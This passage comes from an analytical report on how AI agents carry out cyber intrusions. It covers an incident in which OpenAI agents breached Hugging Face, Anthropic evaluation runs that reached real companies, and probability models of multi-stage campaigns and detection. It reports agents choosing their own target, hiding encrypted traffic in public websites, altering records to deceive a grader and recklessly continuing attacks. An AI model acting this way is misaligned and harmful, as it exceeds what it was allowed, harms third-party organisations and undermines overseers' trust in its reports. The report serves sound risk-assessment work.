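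This attack was unusually easy to trace because the organisation behind the agents had their records and, unlike an intelligence service, wanted to help the victim. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Even so, the two companies didn't make the connection until a week after the attack ended.

### The two cases, stage by stage

| Stage | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
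|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | People chose the targets; Claude mapped their systems | Agents chose the target and looked for ways in |
| Initial access | Claude attacked exposed systems after a person approved | Agents used exposed user credentials and a malicious dataset |
| Exploitation | Claude found flaws and wrote exploits | Agents found and used flaws in the dataset service |
| Lateral movement | Claude tried stolen passwords; people approved access to sensitive systems | Stolen credentials opened several clusters |
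| Persistence | Claude created a backdoor account; other teams apparently took over some access | Agents replaced lost connections during about two and a half days inside |
| Exfiltration | Claude sorted the data; people decided what to take | Agents took benchmark datasets and private code |
| Operational security | Disguised requests; Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts | Encrypted messages through public websites; the activity still set off alerts |

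The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out more stages of an intrusion than any public test covers, without a person approving each step. They also chose their own target, which is new evidence because the tests name the target for the agent. The choice was fairly easy, however, because Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for AI benchmarks. A spy may have to find out which of a ministry's suppliers holds the plans for a particular weapon.

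In exploit tests, the agent can usually study the software in advance. The agents at Hugging Face found flaws in a service the company ran for itself, and the first flaw gave them some of the code they needed to study it further. Using private software therefore protects a company less, at least when outsiders can send data for that software to process.

Once inside, they relied mainly on stolen credentials, as the SolarWinds attackers had. According to noze, their main methods of moving between systems all used credentials instead of exploits. A test that measures only exploit writing would miss much of what made them successful.

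The research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed AISI's Zero Energy range, also contributed. One Sol agent reproduced the exploit against another machine and obtained temporary credentials. Hugging Face's systems then blocked its attempts to reach more of the cluster. This suggests that a weaker model can achieve more when it can build on a stronger model's discoveries. OpenAI did not repeat the incident without the research model, so nobody knows how far Sol would have got alone.

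Real intrusions give mixed evidence on whether AI agents can keep their access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agents rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed a path. That is harder than surviving the scheduled restarts in CyberPersistBench, because people were trying to remove the agents. But the intrusion ended once Hugging Face cut the network connection, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. The GTG-1002 case does not show that Claude could keep access for months either, because Anthropic saw signs that human teams took over access for longer operations.

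### Why thousands of failures did not matter

Most of the recovered actions achieved nothing. Hugging Face attributes the agents' success to the number of paths they tried, according to the excerpts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents changed course when blocked and went back to earlier leads.

A failed attempt wasted a little of the agents' computing time, but a success gained them far more because the agent that made it could tell the others. Within hours of the first malicious upload, hundreds of agents were using the same method to get data. If only one action in 1,000 had opened a new route, 17,600 actions would have opened about 17, and the agents needed far fewer.

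The failures also made the attack harder to understand. Hugging Face says the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. The agents encrypted much of their traffic and sent it through ordinary public websites, so they did not need their own servers. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic.

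All this depended on how slowly anyone reacted. Suppose each action inside a network has a one-in-1,000 chance of prompting a defender to step in. An intruder would then have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without interference, and almost no chance of completing 10,000. The real chance would vary from action to action. Against a team that investigates quickly, though, the same persistence could get the agents caught.

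It is unclear how hard the agents tried to stay hidden from Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents altered records to deceive the test's automatic grader, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agents made every destructive request to its cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. This precaution limits damage but does not hide an intruder.

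### Other tests that reached real organisations

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Claude had been told to find a flag in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet.

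In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public collection of Python programs. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 stole credentials from that system and used them to get further into the company's network. In AISI's July incident, by contrast, a human reviewer had to approve the malicious code and refused. Getting in through supplied software was much easier where a system installed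 the package without anyone looking at it first.

Anthropic says Claude used basic methods in all three incidents, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. These cases show how exposed some real systems are, but they are weak evidence of advanced skill.

A Meta model also broke into another company's systems during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Irregular, which ran the test, as saying the incident did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular, which had also supplied the test environment in Anthropic's three cases, had reason to play down the Meta incident, but its description fits what Anthropic reported.

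### State campaigns after GTG-1002

No public account of a later state campaign appears to describe the AI's part in as much detail. The FBI's warning about the AI attack tool Artex is evidence that some state-sponsored groups use it, but doesn't show how much of any spying campaign the AI carried out.

The Mexican government breach that MITRE added to its catalogue is larger in some respects. ai-era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes one operator using two AI services against nine government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit disclosed it in February 2026 after recovering some of the attacker's materials. Nobody has publicly attributed it to a state. If the account is right, the breach shows how much one person can attempt with AI, but it does not show that the operator went unnoticed inside any one target for seven weeks.

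### Which intrusions become public

Public reports can cover only intrusions that somebody has discovered, and noisy ones are easier to discover. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 intrusions, 80 noisy and 20 quiet. If defenders discover half of the noisy ones and a tenth of the quiet ones, they will know of 40 noisy intrusions and two quiet ones. Quiet intrusions would be a fifth of the total but only about a twentieth of the known cases.

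GTG-1002 was discovered because the group used a service whose provider was looking for misuse. A state running its own model would avoid that risk. Public cases may therefore make AI-assisted spies seem easier to detect, and more dependent on commercial models, than they are.

Anthropic's incidents are a useful exception because the company found them in its own records, without relying on the victims to notice. Its first search missed a set of records in which it later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. An outside investigator trying to count a foreign government's intrusions has no comparable records to search.

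The victims and AI companies also decide what to publish. A victim may want to reassure its customers, while an AI company may want to show that it caught the misuse or that its models are powerful. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of its incident records, since it was protecting the affected organisations, but outsiders still can't check the details.

First accounts can also be wrong. Anthropic initially described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with Claude's behaviour. After further study, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The explanation for why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face also changed within a month.

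The Hugging Face case is better supported than GTG-1002 because both the attacker's side and the victim's side published detailed reports, and the stolen credentials in their records matched. METR and Redwood also examined the agents' behaviour independently, though their study did not focus on the damage at Hugging Face. The broad sequence of events is therefore fairly well established.

### How well defended were the victims?

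OpenAI writes that the incident showed agents could attack "hardened production environments", a description that fits Hugging Face's network only loosely. The network had monitoring, alerts and a security team, so it was a more realistic test than an undefended range. But Hugging Face's own report lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses, and one misconfigured account gave access to several clusters. Hugging Face also has to accept files from strangers, which a secret research site can refuse to do.

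Anthropic did not name GTG-1002's victims or describe their defences. Some were government agencies and major technology companies, but even a well-guarded organisation can have a neglected system. Neither case shows an AI agent entering a site built to anything like Security Level 5.

VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* relays a second-hand claim, reported in The Economist, about an authorised test on much more sensitive networks. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reportedly said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

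If that is accurate, it is a strong reason not to assume that classified networks are out of reach. But the published claim omits where the model started, what access it had, whether anyone tried to stop it and what counted as breaking in. These details matter because a model that started with an account on a classified network would not have had to get past the barrier that keeps most outsiders out.

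## Does success at single stages predict success in a whole campaign?

Success at single stages is a poor predictor of success in a whole campaign. An AI agent that does well at each stage separately may still fail at most campaigns, because one failure can end a campaign. But an agent that often fails may still succeed if it can keep trying without anyone stopping it. A state also has people for the stages AI does badly, so AI that is good at only one difficult stage could still help it a lot.

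Simple calculations illustrate how these effects work. Inputs without a cited source are invented, so the results do not estimate any real attacker's chances.

### Seven stages in a row

Suppose a campaign succeeds only if all seven stages succeed, the attacker gets one try at each, and the stages are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the odds at the others. The chance of completing the campaign is then the seven stage chances multiplied together. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the whole campaign has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷).

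| Chance at each stage | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |

An attacker can have a high average success rate across stages and still fail most campaigns because of one weak stage. An attacker with a 99% chance of success at each of six stages and a 30% chance at the seventh averages 89%, almost the same as an attacker with a 90% chance at every stage. But the first attacker gets through all seven stages in only 28% of campaigns.

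Public tests cover exploitation and lateral movement much better than the other five stages, so even perfect scores on those two would not show how often an agent would complete a whole campaign. If it always succeeded at those two and had an 80% chance at each of the others, it would complete about a third of its campaigns. With a 50% chance at each of the others, it would complete about 3%.

### Trying again

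Attackers can often retry a failed step, which can greatly raise their chance of completing a campaign. A step that works 30% of the time will work at least once in ten independent tries about 97% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is just under 3%. An attacker with a 30% chance at each of seven stages would complete about one campaign in 4,600 with one try per stage, but about 82% of campaigns with ten tries per stage.

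How much retries help depends on why the attempts fail. A score of 30% might mean that the agent has a 30% chance against every target, or that it always beats three targets in ten and never beats the other seven. In the second case, retrying the same target doesn't help. Testers can distinguish these cases by repeating each task and reporting both the average success rate and the number of tasks the agent solved at least once.

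Failures also have to carry little risk, as they do when an attacker practises on a copy of the target's software. A failed phishing email is riskier because the recipient may report it. An employee who turns down an offer to spy may also report the approach, and failed logins inside the network leave records.

### Getting caught

Suppose each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving the attacker away. Over 17,600 actions, the number Hugging Face recovered from the July intrusion, the attacker would have about a 17% chance of going unnoticed. That chance would rise to 84% if the risk per action were ten times smaller, and fall to almost zero if it were ten times larger.

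The attacker could also reach 84% if it needed only 1,760 actions. A more skilled agent may therefore be harder to catch, even if nobody has taught it stealth, because it wastes fewer attempts.

An attacker's chance of passing a stage depends on both retries and detection. Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught and thrown out, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If the attacker keeps trying until one of the first two things happens, the chance of passing the stage is the chance of success divided by the sum of the two chances, which is 30 divided by 35, or 86%.

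| Risk of being caught per attempt | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 79% |
| 5% | 86% | 34% |
| 30% | 50% | Under 1% |

The attacker's skill is the same in every row, and only the defender's reaction changes. That change moves the result from certain success to almost certain failure, which is why results from ranges without active defenders are hard to apply to a defended network.

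Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes the view that long brute-force attacks would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that this was too optimistic. The company's tools raised alerts, but staff took about two and a half days to cut off the agents. The calculation should therefore use the chance that somebody acts in time.

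### Where independence fails

Real stages are not independent, partly because weaknesses cluster. An organisation that installs updates late may also have weak passwords and nobody reading its logs. Suppose half of all organisations are weak, giving an attacker a 99% chance of success at each stage, and half are strong, giving an 81% chance. The average is 90% per stage, as in the first example, but the attacker would complete 93% of campaigns against the weak organisations and 23% against the strong ones. An attacker who will accept any victim can look for a weak organisation, while a spy may need to get into a particular strong one.

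Success at one stage can also make later stages easier or unnecessary. An administrator's password may let an intruder move through the network, return next month and open the files without another exploit. Attackers used stolen credentials for much of this in both the SolarWinds and Hugging Face intrusions. Multiplying the chances of success at seven stages as if they were independent would then underestimate the attacker's overall chance of success.

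Conversely, a careless success at one stage can cause trouble later. An exploit that crashes a server may let the attacker in but also trigger an investigation that ends the campaign a week later. A test that stops at the break-in would score this as a complete success.

The number of acceptable targets also matters. An attacker with a 5% chance against each of 50 unrelated organisations has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, while a spy who needs a particular organisation has only a 5% chance. But a spy may also have several targets, because other organisations sometimes hold copies of the same information. Suppose a ministry and four of its suppliers all have the plans for a weapon, and the spy has a 5% chance at the ministry and a 20% chance at each supplier. The chance of getting the plans from at least one of them is 61%. It would be lower if a failed attempt at one supplier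 led the ministry to warn the others.

### Irregular's short tasks and long scenarios

Irregular's tests allow a rough check of this reasoning, because the company gave the same two OpenAI models both short tasks and long scenarios. Each short task has a narrow, well-defined goal. The scenarios, from the benchmark described in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, require an agent to plan an attack with several stages, adapt to what it finds and recover from failures.

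| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exploitation tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Anyone who saw only the network and exploitation scores would have expected both models to do much better on the scenarios. If each scenario consisted of six network tasks and six exploitation tasks, multiplying the success rates for those tasks would predict a score of 26% for Sol, which is close to its actual result. But the same calculation predicts 100% for Astra, which scored 59%.

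Astra's shortfall has several possible explanations. The steps within the scenarios may be harder than the short tasks. They wouldn't need to be much harder, since a 95% success rate on each of ten steps gives about 60% overall. Astra may also have been worse at planning and recovering from mistakes than at the individual steps. If the scenarios required evasion, a single evasion step with a 52% success rate could account for the whole gap. Irregular's assessment of Astra gives only overall scores, so it does not show which explanation is right.

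The short tasks differ from those in the scenarios, so the gap in success cannot be attributed entirely to the difficulty of linking steps. A better experiment would split each scenario into steps, start the agent at the beginning of each one with everything it needs from the previous steps, and measure its success rate on each. Testers could then multiply those rates and compare the product with the success rate of complete runs. If complete runs succeeded less often, the agent would have trouble carrying information or plans from one step to the next.

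Comparing the two models is more informative. Astra beat Sol by 6 percentage points on the network tasks and 15 on the exploitation tasks, but by 32 on the scenarios. This pattern is unsurprising because the chances of success at each step multiply. Over 12 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing them all from 28% to 54%. A model that already scores 94% on short tasks also has little room to improve on them. A small difference on short tasks can therefore become a large one on a whole network, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy range.

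Irregular also reports that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Assuming it had the same number of attempts at each, about three-quarters of its failures were on scenarios that it solved in another attempt. Retries could fix many such failures if the real target allowed another attempt.

This evidence still comes from two models by one company, tested on ten scenarios. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines five categories of test and includes exercises in which agents must attack opponents and protect their own systems at the same time, but its designers "cannot yet guarantee" that benchmark results carry over to real cybersecurity work.

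### AI as one part of a state's team

The calculations so far assume that the AI has to run the whole campaign. That assumption doesn't fit a state that already employs people who can choose targets, recruit insiders and maintain long-term access to a network. Such a state may lack only one thing, such as a working exploit for its target's software.

Suppose that a state's staff have a 90% chance of success at each of six stages but only a 20% chance at the seventh, exploitation. They would complete about 11% of their campaigns. If AI raised their chance at exploitation to 90%, they would complete 48%, more than four times as many, even though the AI did only one of the seven stages. If their chance at exploitation had already been 85%, the same AI would have raised the total only from 45% to 48%.

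AI could also increase the number of campaigns. A unit with enough operators for ten campaigns a year but enough exploits for only three could run all ten if AI supplied the missing exploits. Each campaign would be no more sophisticated than before, but the unit could go after targets it had previously judged not worth an exploit.

This argument is a good reason to take high exploit scores seriously, even though no public test covers a whole campaign. The NCSC made a similar judgement in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which said the most significant development would very probably be AI help with finding flaws and writing exploits. The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states with enough money, expertise and good training data could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

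The argument is weaker if the state already has the exploits it needs. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that the victim could have patched but didn't. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. A state can therefore probably break into many targets without a new exploit.

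But those figures mostly describe organisations that were easier to enter than a state's hardest targets. A well-run defence laboratory installs fixes quickly and protects its accounts, which removes the easier routes and makes an attacker more likely to need a zero-day. If the laboratory is cut off from the internet, the attacker may first need an insider, and better exploits will not help much until somebody is in place to deliver them.

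### How much does AI help people who are already good at this?

AISI and Irregular tested Astra working alone, so their results do not measure its uplift to skilled operators.

In January 2024 the NCSC published a table of how much it expected AI to help attackers at different stages. It predicted that AI would make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective, but would give the most capable states only minimal help with lateral movement. These were expert judgements, not measurements. The judgement about lateral movement now looks dated, given how well the newest models do in simulated networks. It could still be right in a narrower sense, because people who are already good at moving through networks may gain little except time.

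Researchers could measure uplift by asking experienced operators to attack copies of the same network, half with AI and half without. The 2024 phishing study made a small comparison of this kind, in which AI-generated emails checked by a person did about as well as emails written by human experts. Its groups were too small to reveal a modest benefit, and the study covered only one task.

A trial with whole intrusions would need many more skilled people. To distinguish reliably between a 50% success rate without AI and 75% with it, researchers would need nearly 60 operators or teams in each group. Few organisations could spare that many. Measuring the time each team takes could give a useful answer with fewer people, especially if AI cuts a month of work to a week.

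How much AI helps beginners is a poor guide to how much it helps state operators. In describing CyScenarioBench, Irregular stresses the risk that AI will help low-skilled attackers, which is a sensible concern for a company that tests public models. A beginner may benefit greatly from explanations that an intelligence officer does not need. The officer may benefit more from a hundred agents searching for flaws at once, because the officer can tell which findings are worth using.

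### The "or" in OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's "Critical" rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. According to both OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the later *Path to Astra*, a model can qualify either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or by carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A model can therefore be rated Critical without having attempted a campaign.

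On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. *Path to Astra* does not name the condition the model met, but its evidence suggests it was the first. OpenAI cites Astra's scores on exploit benchmarks and its exploit chains against a browser and an operating system. This evidence covers only exploit development, not choosing a target, moving through an organisation or removing data.

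OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which explains the rating in plain language, also matches the first condition. It states that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", and in a real campaign someone has to provide that access.

The public evidence is stronger on whether Astra can do this at all than on whether it can do it to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's expert assessments covered only one product of each kind. AISI's Zero Energy results are closer to the "many" condition, but AISI published them three months after OpenAI assigned the rating.

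The "or" in the definition of "Critical" still makes sense as a rule for deciding on safeguards. If a state can supply the rest of the campaign, a model that produces zero-days may be dangerous enough to restrict. But a "Critical" rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model can run a state-grade campaign alone.

A state would also have to get this help from a model with safeguards, unless it had a comparable model of its own. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round Astra's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. But OpenAI also monitors for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker who kept trying might lose the account. One answer would also rarely be enough,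 because building an exploit takes many steps.

### How the NCSC's forecasts have changed

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, so the NCSC still saw a considerable chance of such attacks in that period. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

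Among events since then, the GTG-1002 spying campaign fits the forecast well, since people made the important decisions. The Hugging Face intrusion fits less well because no person directed the agents, but they relied on exposed credentials and overly broad access, so it is debatable whether the attack was "advanced". In Zero Energy, the Astra models defeated a hardened network, but they began inside it and had to steal only a proof of success.

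Read strictly, the forecast has held so far, because no well-documented public case shows an AI system carrying out every stage of an advanced campaign against a hardened organisation. But AI agents have come much closer to doing so than most readers would have expected from the NCSC's 2025 wording. An AI system could also have already done it in a secret operation.

In November 2026 the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment that looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review, released the same month, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. "Highly likely" means about 80 to 90% on the British probability scale. Constantin reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thinks it "almost certain" that AI will act as a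 force multiplier.

These judgements are about how commonly states will use AI, a different question from the one in the 2025 forecast. A state could use AI in every operation while people still made all the important decisions. Another part of the review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), forecasts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers without fundamentally changing their goals. More speed and scale would mean more attempts against more targets, which can make success likely even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

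Much of that pressure may fall on old weaknesses. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes an NCSC projection that attackers will very probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology within critical infrastructure. Exploiting those flaws would require much less AI capability than running a whole campaign against a hardened site.

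Martin says the NCSC also expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the network and can monitor it, change it and decide what behaviour to allow. By adding monitoring or cancelling passwords, they can make every action riskier for the attacker. The NCSC adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and disciplined use of AI for defence. An organisation that collects alerts but takes days to act on them loses much of this advantage.

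KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability" after AISI published them in December. The NCSC also told organisations that their cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks also dates from 2025 or earlier.
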